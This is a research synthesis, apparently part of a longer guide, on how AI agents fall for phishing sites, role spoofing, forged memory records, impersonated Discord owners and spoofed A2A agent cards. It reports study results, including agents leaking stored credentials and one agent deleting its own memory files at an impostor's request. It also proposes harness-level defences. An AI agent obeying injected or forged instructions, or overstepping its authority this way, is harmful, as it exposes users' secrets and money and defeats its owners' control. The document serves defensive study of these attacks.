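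### Finding the real site

An agent that ignores a fake message about a bill protects the password, but Ana may still have a real bill to pay. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a separate recovery test, in which each phishing message was about a real task. The agent could find the service's real login address in the vault, or its official domain in an earlier email. To succeed, it had to enter the correct password at the real site without leaking anything to the fake one.

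GPT-5-mini recovered most often, in 27.7% of the 672 cases that had a safe route. It leaked data in 10.4% and did neither in the rest. No other model recovered in more than 13.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never recovered and never leaked data, but it flagged the problem in 722 of all 768 recovery cases. Many users would prefer an agent that flags the problem to one that looks for another way to log in.

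GPT-5-mini recovered in 38.1% of cases when the vault held the full login address, and in 17.3% when the model had to find the domain in an old email. Even after logging in to the genuine service, Qwen3.5-9B gave data to the fake one in 12 runs.

### Reconstructed scam sites and consent phishing

For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent agents to them with ordinary requests, such as buying a product or opening an account. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, for instance by paying or submitting a password. The six models were deceived in 11% to 35% of runs overall, but in only 4% to 10% of runs on the 44 credential-phishing sites.

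In consent phishing, a malicious application requests access to an account through OAuth, and approving the request gives the application a token without revealing a password. Deception rates for this attack ranged from 0% for Qwen3.8 Flash to 60% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but they come from only four sites. The rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests five tasks per model, so 60% probably means three failures. Even if the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for three failures in five would be about 15% to 95%. The result is a reason to test consent screens properly, but it does not show that they are more dangerous than fake login pages.

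Agents were much more careful with secrets than with money. After raising a concern, they still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 runs that involved a payment, but in only 3 of 360 that involved passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees, so a fraudulent hotel might be able to add charges within Ana's €900 limit.

The agents rarely relied on the web address. Hiding it from three of the models raised the deception rate by only two percentage points, and 3.2% of the agents' warnings cited the address alone. They didn't need it because Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site showed a sign of fraud before the final step, but a faithful copy of the hotel's login page might not show one.

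### Fixed and adapted phishing emails

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested whether agents that handle old phishing emails safely also resist new ones. Each agent read an email and chose an action, such as reporting it, clicking a link or drafting a reply. All six agents chose a safe action every time when the phishing emails came from public collections.

The researchers then had a language model write new emails. A second model revised the writer's instructions based on how the target agent had responded. It kept revisions that made the agent do worse, but rejected any that produced unrealistic emails. Compliance was the share of phishing emails for which the agent chose an unsafe action or drafted an unsafe reply. Between the unrevised and the adapted emails, it rose from 8.3% to 83.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 8.3% to 58.3% for Kimi K2.5, from zero to 25% for Grok 4.20 and from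 zero to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never complied with the emails adapted to them.

Each of these percentages comes from about 12 phishing emails, so 83.3% means ten emails. The percentages also match the results of the attacker's best round out of 25, so luck has probably made them somewhat too high. But for Qwen and Kimi, the contrast with the public emails is too large to dismiss. Emails that created urgency were more likely to be detected than those that appeared to continue existing work, so an agent that looks mainly for urgency would miss the more dangerous ones.

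An agent that detects most phishing emails could also mistake genuine ones for phishing. Tan and colleagues counted an email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. In one batch, GPT-5.6 detected all 11 phishing emails but also reported five of the nine genuine ones. If Ana's agent did the same, it could easily miss a real change to her booking.

### Why the failure rates differ

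Two more studies found much higher failure rates. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless instructions that led to phishing sites. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added unnecessary login prompts to copies of ordinary web pages.

| Test | Agent's task | Attacker's material | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
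| Ahmed and colleagues, directed | Log in at an address from the user | Fixed pages | Submitting account data | 19.9–76.7% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, autonomous | Sort an inbox | Fixed messages and pages | Submitting account data | 1.8–41.4% |
| Wu and colleagues, credential phishing | Carry out a request on a scam site | Fixed sites with a visible sign of fraud | Taking the final step | 4–10% |
| Tan and colleagues, public emails | Choose how to handle an email | Old emails | Choosing an unsafe action or drafting an unsafe reply | 0% |
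| Tan and colleagues, adapted emails | Choose how to handle an email | Emails revised against that agent | Choosing an unsafe action or drafting an unsafe reply | 0–83.3% |
| Ding and colleagues, single agents | Carry out a computer task | Fixed replicas of phishing sites | Causing harm in any of three runs | 57.8–100% |
| Guo and colleagues | Do a web task | Login prompts fitted to each page | Entering private data | 86% on average |

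The results vary partly because the models differ. The two models that never complied with the emails adapted to them came from Anthropic and Google, while the worst results in the directed login test came from two small open-weight models. Guo and colleagues used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so their average may not apply to current ones.

The task can matter more than the model. GPT-5.6 Luna leaked data in 49.9% of directed logins but was deceived in 6% of the credential-phishing runs on reconstructed scam sites. In the directed test, the user supplied the address and asked the model to log in, and the address was often the only clue that the site was fake. The reconstructed sites gave the model other reasons to stop.

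Scoring changes the numbers as well. Ding and colleagues counted a task as a failure if any one of three runs caused harm. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 57.8% of their phishing tasks by this rule. If every run had the same independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure in three would be

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>

and a result of 57.8% would correspond to *p* = 25%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the average rate per run was probably higher. It would be 57.8% if the same tasks failed in every run and the others never did. Tan and colleagues scored only the chosen action or draft. An agent that clicks a link might still stop at the login page, and a harness might block an unsafe reply, so their compliance rates do not show how many secrets would reach an attacker.

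### Keeping secrets out of the model's reach

Some agents disclose secrets without any deception. In *Phishing the agent*, Okta threat researchers Kirk and Daly (2026) asked an agent running an uncensored model to fill in an inquiry form on a mock pie shop's website. When the form asked for an email address, the agent entered all its stored credentials in that field, including passwords and API keys. Kirk and Daly argue that an agent cannot expose secrets it never received. Okta has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells tools for controlling agents' access, but the argument is sound. The test was a single run, which is enough to show that the problem exists.

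A password manager can apply this principle to logins. It stores Ana's password with the hotel's domain and releases it in four steps.

1. The model asks to log in, without receiving the password.
2. The password manager reads the page's actual domain from the browser and compares it with the stored one.
3. If the domains match and the connection is secure, it fills in the password.
4. The harness tells the model only whether the login succeeded.

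The comparison fails on a lookalike site, however convincing the page is. A passkey gives stronger protection because the site never receives a reusable secret. The browser offers the key only on the domain Ana created it for, and the signed login data includes the site's address, so a fake site cannot use it to log in to the real one. Many passkeys also require a fingerprint or PIN, which involves Ana in the login but prevents the agent from logging in while she sleeps.

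A system that strictly enforced the domain and a secure connection would block password entry under all eight of the faults that Ahmed and colleagues tested. They did not test such a system. They used a vault policy to instruct the model to release data only to official domains, but nothing enforced the policy. With this policy in the autonomous test, GPT-5-mini still leaked data in 15.6% of phishing runs and Llama in 46.9%.

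Guo and colleagues cite research showing that autofill can expose passwords without any action by the user, and that malicious scripts or browser extensions can read a password once it is on the page. The password manager should therefore fill a password only on request, and the harness should hide the completed field from the model. The model should also have no other way to open the password store. In another test by Kirk and Daly, an agent accepted a suggestion to copy login cookies from one browser into another. The attempt failed for technical reasons, but a stolen cookie can give access to an account without its password.

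### What domain binding leaves open

Consent phishing can bypass both password managers and passkeys. The malicious application sends Ana's agent to the calendar company's genuine login page. The domain is correct, so the password manager fills in the password, or the passkey signs the login challenge. If the agent then approves the application's request, the attacker receives a valid token. Preventing this requires a separate check on the application and the access it requests. Ana's firm could allow only applications on an approved list, and the harness could require Ana's approval before the model authorizes a new one.

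Domain binding also depends on an earlier, trustworthy registration. If Ana has never used the hotel before, the password manager has no saved domain to compare. A fraudulent shop operating under its own name is even harder to detect, because its domain matches that name. Wu and colleagues found that sites with a plausible domain under their own brand had 2.36 times the odds of deceiving an agent.

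Card numbers and passport details need different protection because Ana has legitimate reasons to give them to many sites. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, agents that had submitted a password to a fake site then gave it identity and financial details when a second page asked for them. A payment service could limit the loss by issuing a card number that works for only one merchant and one amount. This would not protect a passport number, which Ana cannot easily replace.

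A weakness remains when the password manager refuses to fill in a password, which can happen if a legitimate company moves its login page to a new domain. An agent trying to finish the job may then ask Ana to paste the password into a chat. Kirk and Daly saw an agent ask for credentials this way over Telegram, where its chats were not end-to-end encrypted. It is safer for the harness to open the login address saved with the password and to ask Ana, outside the chat, to confirm any new domain.

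## How agents decide who is giving them orders

A password manager can protect Ana's password on a lookalike site because the browser identifies the site's domain. The message from the supposed travel desk, which gives new dates and a new account, has no equally definite identifier. Before acting on it, the agent has to work out whether the sender has any authority over Ana's trip.

### Which cues the harness can guarantee

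The harness labels each message with a role. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, user messages come from whoever is using the agent, and tool messages hold the results of tool calls, such as web pages and emails. Models learn to prioritize these sources in that order, which is called the instruction hierarchy. An attacker who makes tool output pass for a user message gains the user's authority without having to make the model break its rules.

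On a chat platform, several people may be able to write to an agent. The platform gives each account a permanent number, and the account holder chooses a display name. The agent may also have notes from earlier sessions, and a sender can say who they are.

| Cue | Who controls it | What the harness can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Role (system, user or tool) | The harness | Which channel the text came through, but not who wrote it |
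| Account number | The chat platform | That the same account sent an earlier message, if the harness takes the number from the platform and not from the text |
| Display name | The account's holder | Nothing |
| Remembered fact | Anyone who can write to the agent's memory | Nothing, unless the harness recorded and protected its source |
| Plain assertion | The sender | Nothing |

An attacker who has broken into a travel desk's account sends messages with the correct account number. A model can also receive a correctly labelled message and respond as though someone else had sent it.

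### A copied display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents on the chat platform Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to chat channels, memory files and tools. The target in the eighth case was Ash, an agent that used the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris.

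The attacker asked Ash several times for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The attacker then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps its user ID when its display name changes, and Ash noticed that the name and ID didn't match and refused again.

The attacker then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded. Ash accepted the attacker as Chris, relying mainly on the display name and the tone of the messages, and began preparing to shut down when asked. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of the people it had dealt with, as the attacker instructed. The attacker also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

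Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check it in any channel. They call this a partial fix because it works only on Discord. Other services through which the agent takes orders may not have a stable number to check.

The fix also relies on the model to compare the numbers. Ash could edit its own instruction files, so an attacker who got past the check once could replace Chris's number with their own. It would be safer for code in the harness to compare the numbers before the model reads the message, and to keep the owner's number where the agent cannot change it.

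The case shows that this attack is possible but not how often it would work. In the web version of their report, Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate failure rates. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against having one agent serve several users or giving strangers direct access to its channels. Moving to the new channel made the conversation private and also removed Ash's history with the attacker. We therefore don't know whether Ash would have accepted the false name in a private channel if it had remembered the earlier requests, or in a public one if it had not.

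### Tool output that poses as the user

An impostor who can't send the agent a chat message may still be able to put text on a web page that the agent reads. Before the model reads a conversation, software converts it into tokens, which are short pieces of text. The software separates the messages with special markers and puts the sender's role directly after each opening marker. A web page cannot contain a real marker, because the software converts any typed copy into ordinary characters.

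A model could therefore identify every sender by finding the last real marker and reading the role after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) showed that models often fail to do this. In the paper's attack, role spoofing, a tool result contains text that imitates both the markers and the way users write, so that the model responds as if its user had sent a new request.

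They tested the attack in two settings. One was AgentDojo, an existing environment for testing prompt injection, from which they used the workspace tasks. Some of AgentDojo's malicious tasks are so plainly harmful that a model may refuse them even when its real user asks. The researchers therefore measured how often each model carried out the malicious tasks for a real user, and scaled the attack's success by that rate:

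ratio = success rate when injected ÷ success rate when the user asks

A ratio of 100% means that the model obeyed the impostor as often as it obeyed the user.

The researchers built the other setting themselves, with 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. Any task could serve as the user's request or the attacker's, so most of the attacker's requests were ordinary, though about a third of the possible attacks involved something sensitive, such as redirecting payments. Here they counted how often the agent completed the attacker's task and did not scale the result.

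| Model | AgentDojo: user asks | AgentDojo: injected | AgentDojo: ratio | Researchers' own tasks: injected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | – |
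| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | – | 98.5% |

On the researchers' own tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model was no safer in AgentDojo, where its ratio was 96.3%. The AgentDojo success rates look much lower, but mainly because the models often failed or refused to do the same tasks for a real user. Claude Opus 5 carried out only 29.7% of the injected tasks, which was slightly more than it did for the user. (The difference is within the margin of error.)

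The researchers gave the attacker an advantage by inserting the text into tool results exactly as written. AgentDojo normally puts tool results into a format that alters some characters, which can spoil an imitation. With this format on, the attack still had a ratio of 86.6% against GPT-5.4 but failed against Claude Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON, another common format, and altered the attack's line breaks and quotation marks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. An operator who relies on formatting to block one version of the attack could therefore still be exposed to another.

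### Why the imitation works, and a way to detect it

In ordinary training data, a message's style, apparent structure and real markers nearly always point to the same sender. A model can learn to rely on any of these cues and make few mistakes until an attacker sends a message in which they conflict.

To find out which cues models use, Edelman and colleagues showed them conversations and asked whether a snippet came from a tool. Some conversations had misleading content, and others had a tool result with false markers around random internet text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by misleading content but failed on false markers, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't support a firm ranking of models.

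Training against one kind of deception gave little protection from the other. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist false markers. The first copy identified the sender correctly in every new test with misleading content, but in only 36.2% of tests with false markers in other models' formats and in none with false markers in Qwen's own format. The second copy identified the sender correctly in every test with new false markers, but in none with misleading content. This may explain why developers can make a model much better at resisting ordinary prompt injections and still leave it open to role spoofing.

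Edelman and colleagues propose a mitigation that compares each message's true role, which the harness already tracks, with the role the model seems to give it. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict for each token whether the model is treating it as tool output. If the model seems to be treating part of a tool result as a user's message, the software raises an alarm. The probes worked best when trained on artificial conversations filled with random tokens, probably because these contain no stylistic clues.

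They tested the probes on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. On both, the probes detected over 99% of the attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms in roughly 2,150 clean samples. The researchers also asked the model who had sent a passage. This exposed every attack until they added a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to a tool. The detection rate from asking then fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen, while the probes still detected every attack.

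These results are excellent, but the attacks were not designed to evade the probes. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, so the provider of a closed model would have to run it for its customers. It also detects only text whose source the model misidentifies. If text on a hotel's web page persuades the agent to do something, the probe won't detect the attack as long as the model correctly identifies the text as part of a web page.

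### False authority in memory

Anything an agent saves can influence it long after the conversation ends. In another of the *Agents of Chaos* cases, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server. Ash treated the linked document as a source of rules, so the researcher never had to pose as Chris.

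In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested false authority in memory on a much larger scale. The test covered 46 endpoints (models reached by name through an online gateway) and produced measurements for 45. Each agent managed files and had two conflicting records in its memory: an instruction to preserve a project directory, and a forged notice that claimed high-level authority and ordered the directory's deletion. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. Leong counted a failure when the model issued the deletion command, which went to a simulated system.

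When the record carried a forged claim of authority, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the deletion command in all of their 150 trials. Without the claim, they did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, so the forged authority accounts for all of GPT-4.1-mini's failures but less than half of Gemini's. It also raised the deletion rate of o4-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, by 88 percentage points. Anthropic's models produced no deletions in more than 2,400 trials.

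A forged notice differs from a plain one in several ways, including its length and the reasons it gives. Leong therefore ran a matched control of 600 trials, with 50 for each combination of three models and four memory conditions. This time the system prompt gave the agent read-only access, and the user asked for the deletion in every trial.

| What the memory contained | Trials with a deletion command |
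|---|---:|
| A claim that the agent's permissions had been raised temporarily | 53 of 150 |
| An equally long practical reason for the deletion | 0 of 150 |
| A record forbidding the deletion | 0 of 150 |
| No record | 0 of 150 |

The false permission itself led to deletions, since a practical reason of the same length had no effect. But 50 of the 53 deletions came from GPT-4.1-mini, three came from GPT-5.1, and none came from GPT-5.5. The control is therefore clear evidence of how one older model can fail, but little evidence about models in general.

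When nothing forbids an action, an impostor may not need to claim authority. In a separate test with a permissive system prompt, Leong put a casual request in the agent's memory from a colleague who explained that the directory held old scratch files but claimed no rank or special permission. All ten endpoints tested carried out the request, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six obeyed it more often than the forged notice. For Ana's agent, a friendly note about a changed booking could be more dangerous than one marked urgent and official.

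### How firm the memory results are

The fixed notice in the sweep is close to a worst case. Leong also tried 50 wordings on 29 endpoints, and the average failure rate depended heavily on what counted as a failure. It was 1.21% under the rule Leong set before the experiment, which counted only commands that named the protected directory. It rose to 12.9% when Leong also counted commands to delete a folder containing that directory, and to 20.2% when any deletion counted. The 12.9% figure makes more practical sense because deleting a folder normally deletes its contents, but Leong chose that rule after seeing the data.

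These numbers come from the second version of the paper, dated October 20, which tells readers not to cite the first version for its main results. The first version reported that GPT-4.1-mini recognised the authority claim as fabricated in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. The recognition figure came from a keyword search, which mostly picked up statements that there was no sign of fabrication. When Leong repeated the experiment, two other models judged the 150 responses, and in none did both find that GPT-4.1-mini had treated the claim as fabricated. GPT-4.1-mini had examined the notice, found it plausible and deleted the files.

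The correction counts in Leong's favour, but the paper comes with no code or data, so outsiders can't check the new figures either. The gateway also reports only each model's name, so the exact version tested is somewhat uncertain.

### Familiar names and home-made tests

A sender's name can influence an agent even if nobody has verified it. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents realistic workspaces with files, emails and colleagues, and planted malicious content in material the agents would read while working. One comparison used eight cases in which the attacker wanted an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to leak information about a company's computer systems. Each case had five planted secrets.

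When the workspace identified colleagues by name, and those names matched the senders of the malicious emails, the agent leaked 40 of 40 secrets. It leaked 19 of 40 when the researchers replaced every name with a role title, such as "the incident commander", and left the malicious content unchanged. Wei and colleagues conclude that identity verification is a main part of how the agent decides whom to trust. "Verification" overstates this check, because the agent only matched a name against other names in its files, and an attacker can copy a name.

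The effect of names is plausible but uncertain in size, because the 40 secrets come from only eight cases and one model. With names, the attack worked perfectly in these cases, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in about 65% of comparable cases across the whole benchmark. If the eight cases were unusually easy for the attacker, almost any change to the workspace would have reduced the leaks.

An impostor sometimes does better by claiming a lower rank. In another case, an attacker posing as the treasurer, who worked closely with the user, obtained data that an attacker posing as the chief financial officer did not. Similarly, a request to change a hotel booking might seem more natural to Ana's agent coming from the travel desk than from her chief executive.

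Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, studied how models judge a user's identity without a name or account to rely on. They told each of five chat models that the user was one of the model's developers, and all five rejected the claim. They then asked each model to write questions that only a real developer could answer, and supplied detailed technical answers prepared from public information.

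Claude refused to set a test for the user to prove they were a developer, because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but said the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 each wrote a test, graded it and accepted the user as a developer. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset, so it had no correct answer to compare with the user's.

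The user gained no new privileges from being accepted as a developer. When asked, Qwen and Mistral replied that the status gave no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal server names and keys. However, only Llama was actually asked for secrets, and the chat models had no powerful tools to misuse. The paper also reports one outcome per model, not a rate over repeated conversations.

The danger is greater for an agent that keeps a memory. If the harness saved "this user is a verified developer" as a fact, the agent could rely on it in a later session, with no sign that the model had invented the test. Abbas and Xu therefore argue that a model's conversation should never create or change anyone's identity or permissions.

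### Whether newer models resist

Some results support the objection that much of this evidence concerns older models and that the problem will disappear as models improve. In Leong's sweep, later models from the same company tended to be more resistant, and GPT-5.5 never obeyed the forged notice that GPT-4.1-mini obeyed every time. Claude Sonnet 5 withstood an automated attacker that revised its wording over 900 attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash issued no deletion commands in 150 trials across five kinds of calmly worded request.

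But for GPT-5.5, Leong found that the result depended on how the request was worded.

| Wording of the record in memory | GPT-5.5 trials with a deletion command |
|---|---:|
| A forged notice with formal authority and override markers | 0% |
| The same notice without its header | 0% |
| A calm maintenance request that claims no authority | 84.0% |
| A polite notice that the infrastructure team has approved the cleanup | 80.7% |
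| Wording that takes the sender's authority for granted | 98.7% |
| A claim that others have already agreed | 100% |

GPT-5.5 seems to have learned to reject notices that look forged, but it had no way to tell whether a polite request was genuine. Gemini 3.5 Flash also failed in 75.3% of trials with a calmer wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of the four rewordings Leong tried, but it issued the deletion command in 69.3% of trials when the instruction was one item in a routine list of tasks.

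Resistance to one kind of impersonation may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 5 defeated Leong's automated attacker, but on Edelman and colleagues' tasks it obeyed text posing as a user message 98.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, obeyed such text every time.

Some of the zero scores may not reflect resistance to false instructions. In one of Leong's set-ups, Gemini 3 Flash Preview obeyed none of these instructions, but it also carried out none of 50 deletions that the user had authorized. Results for the same model name also changed over time. GPT-5.4 obeyed a forged notice in every trial in July and in none on August 19, but Leong changed the script and the wording in between.

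A clear prohibition seems to help more reliably than a newer model. When Leong gave 15 models read-only access, told them not to delete anything and tried 50 new false claims, 12 of the models, including older ones such as GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, never issued a deletion command. GPT-4.1-mini still issued one in 24% of trials. Because the wording of the claims had changed along with the system prompt, the prohibition may not explain all of the improvement. A prohibition would also be of limited use to Ana, who wants her agent to make payments and change bookings when the right person asks.

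Telling the model to check the sender is less dependable. GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in 6 of 150 trials when told to inspect its memory for forged claims, but in all 150 when given a longer version of the instruction that ended by telling it to go ahead with the user's request.

### Enforcing authority outside the model

Since a forger can write the same words as a genuine sender, Leong built checks that run before the model reads a record and again before a tool acts. When a legitimate program saves a record, it computes a tag from the record and a secret key:

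*t* = HMAC(key, record)

HMAC is a standard function that uses a key to compute a tag for each record, and nobody can predict the tag without the key. Before a record reaches the model, software outside the model recomputes the tag and drops the record if its attached tag is missing or different. A separate gate controls the tools. It holds a token, hidden from the model, that specifies which directory the agent may change, and it checks the path in every deletion command against that token.

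In tests on real files, the software rejected all 750 records that Leong had forged, altered, replayed or left without a tag. Models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted directory, and every attempt failed. The code worked as designed in these tests, but they don't measure how it would fare against a skilled attacker. Leong also did not test what happens if someone steals the key or a token.

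Tagging memory records also doesn't protect against false instructions in web pages and other tool results, so the harness would have to check those sources separately. A tag shows only which program saved a record, so if a trusted program copies a stranger's email into memory and tags it, the record passes the check. In 42 trials, Leong gave an agent a valid token and a false instruction to delete files within the permitted directory, and the agent deleted them in 31.

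Strict enforcement can also block legitimate work. In another of Leong's tests, a system that filtered instructions by their source reduced successful attacks from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate request from a user or a tool for a privileged action. If Ana's harness worked this way, it would block her own changes to her booking as well as an impostor's.

A workable system needs narrower rules about who may ask for what. Ana's harness could accept new dates only from the account number that her firm has registered for the travel desk, and ask Ana, outside the chat, to confirm any new payee. These rules would stop someone who had copied the desk's display name, but not a fraudster who had convinced a real travel-desk employee that the conference had moved, because the false instruction would then come from the right account.

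## How agents identify other agents and tool servers

Ana's harness can check the travel desk's account number because her firm registered it in advance. It has no such record for the company that will drive her from Oslo airport to the hotel, so her agent has to choose a transfer agent from descriptions the candidates wrote about themselves.

### How one agent finds another

In April 2025 Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its web domain. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for the card, eight of them compulsory. The compulsory fields include the agent's name, a description, a list of skills and the address for sending it tasks. The card can also state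 how callers must log in, but A2A makes authentication optional.

Ana's agent acts here as an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others. It finds a transfer agent in four steps.

1. It obtains the web addresses of some candidates. A2A does not prescribe how, so they may come from Ana, from a fixed list or from a registry, which is a searchable directory of agents.
2. The harness downloads their cards and puts the text in front of the model.
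3. The model compares the names, descriptions and skills, and picks a candidate.
4. The harness sends the task to the address on the chosen card.

MCP tool servers work similarly, except that the model chooses tools by their names and descriptions. In both cases, a stranger's text influences the model before the stranger's agent or tool has done anything. In the month of A2A's release, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described how an attacker could publish a forged card on a malicious domain to hijack tasks and collect data.

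### What a signature on a card proves

Agent cards in A2A 1.0 have an optional field for digital signatures. If the transfer company signs its card and Ana's harness has other evidence of which key is the company's, the harness can verify that whoever holds that key approved exactly this text.

Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* warns that A2A supports signing but doesn't enforce it, which makes spoofing possible. An attacker who took over the company's website but not its signing key could publish an unsigned card. Ana's harness would detect this only if it required a signature from this company. The Agent Communication Protocol also lets operators decide whether to enforce signatures on messages. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) tested that protocol and found predictable integrity failures in the less strict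 configurations.

A card with a valid signature from the right company can still make a false claim. Suppose the company's card offers licensed drivers at any hour, but the company has no drivers at night. The signature correctly shows that the company published the offer, but Ana still has no transfer at 2 a.m. A card may also leave out some of what the agent can do. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "capability cloaking" for cases where an agent's card lists only harmless functions while the program behind it has hidden ones. A signature doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the card file.

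### Imitated names and registries

*A2ASecBench* is a set of security tests for A2A systems. Its card-spoofing test gives an agent 11 cards, one genuine and ten that a language model has slightly altered in details such as identifiers. The attack succeeds unless the agent picks the genuine card and rejects the rest. Li and colleagues ran their six kinds of attack on the A2A project's demonstration systems for travel, health care and finance, and several kinds succeeded every time.

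An agent that picked one of the 11 cards at random would fail the spoofing test 91% of the time, so a high rate of successful spoofing doesn't show that the false cards were especially persuasive. The agent may have had no basis for choosing, because a model can't tell an original from a good copy by reading both.

Tool names have the same problem. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) connected an MCP client to two servers that each offered a payment tool with the same name. One server belonged to a bank-approved payment provider and the other to an attacker. The researchers asked the client to authorize a payment through the approved provider 100 times under each of several selection rules.

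| How the client chose between the tools | Condition | Calls to the attacker's server |
|---|---|---:|
| First one listed | Genuine server first | 0 of 100 |
| First one listed | Attacker's server first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match with the task | Genuine description had more signs of trustworthiness | 0 of 100 |
| Best match with the task | Attacker's description had more signs of trustworthiness | 100 of 100 |
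| Best match, with ties broken at random | Attacker had copied the description | 52 of 100 |

The selection seems to have followed coded rules, not a language model's judgement. The runs with 0 or 100 wrong calls therefore repeat one predictable outcome, and the 52 wrong calls came from an even random choice. The experiment doesn't estimate how often real clients go wrong, but it shows that a tool's name and description can't identify its provider. Proper logins would not have helped, since the client could log in correctly to both servers. Ana's harness should identify every tool by both its server and its name, and send payments only to the server her firm has approved. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying tools to providers with certificates or signatures, but leave this for future work.

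A registry could help by refusing duplicate names, checking that each applicant controls its domain, publishing companies' public keys and removing fraudsters. Semgrep notes that A2A has no central registry. If a registry required only a domain check to add a card, a fraudster with a lookalike domain would pass. A server's place in a list can also give it an unearned advantage. In one version of the MCP experiment, the client read server descriptions from a directory and took the first match, so the order of the file names determined which server received the payment request.

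A private registry is safer. Ana's firm could check a few transfer companies by telephone or contract, then list their domains and keys. Her agent could then choose only from that list, which would be inconvenient in a city where the firm has no supplier.

### How a card's wording affects the choice

Genuine agents can also compete unfairly to be chosen. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) generated 106 requests to book plane tickets and asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to choose an agent for each. The agent cards included two versions of the same ticketing agent.

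| Difference between the two cards | Card the models preferred | How often they chose it |
|---|---|---:|
| One name was three times longer, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One card repeated its description three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive, the other negative | Positive | About 98% |
| Both descriptions had a similar tone | Slightly more positive | 84% on average |

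The models' preference for a positive description over a negative one may be sensible, since a negative description can contain a reason to choose another card. Their preference for the repeated description is better evidence of a bias, because the repetition added no information. Qiao and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled the cards, so position may have affected the percentages. But position alone probably doesn't explain them, because the models avoided the card with the lengthened name and preferred the one with the lengthened description. Both models are now old, and a newer one might have different preferences. An attacker could find these by testing different wordings of a card on a public model, which costs very little.

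Qiao and colleagues suggest a standard format for cards and an independent registry that vets them. With a standard format, Ana's agent could compare price, licence number and opening hours without reading advertising, though the company could still lie in these fields.

### Cards found on the public web

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested the standard card address at 36.1 million web domains to find out what real cards contain. They found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This count would not include agents on private networks. The researchers also listed ten ways to manipulate a card.

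| Attacker's aim | Manipulation | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice | Indirect injection | Gives the reading model direct orders |
| | Ranking manipulation | Adds unsupported figures or comparisons |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Asks automated checkers for a favourable verdict |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does |
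| | Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together |
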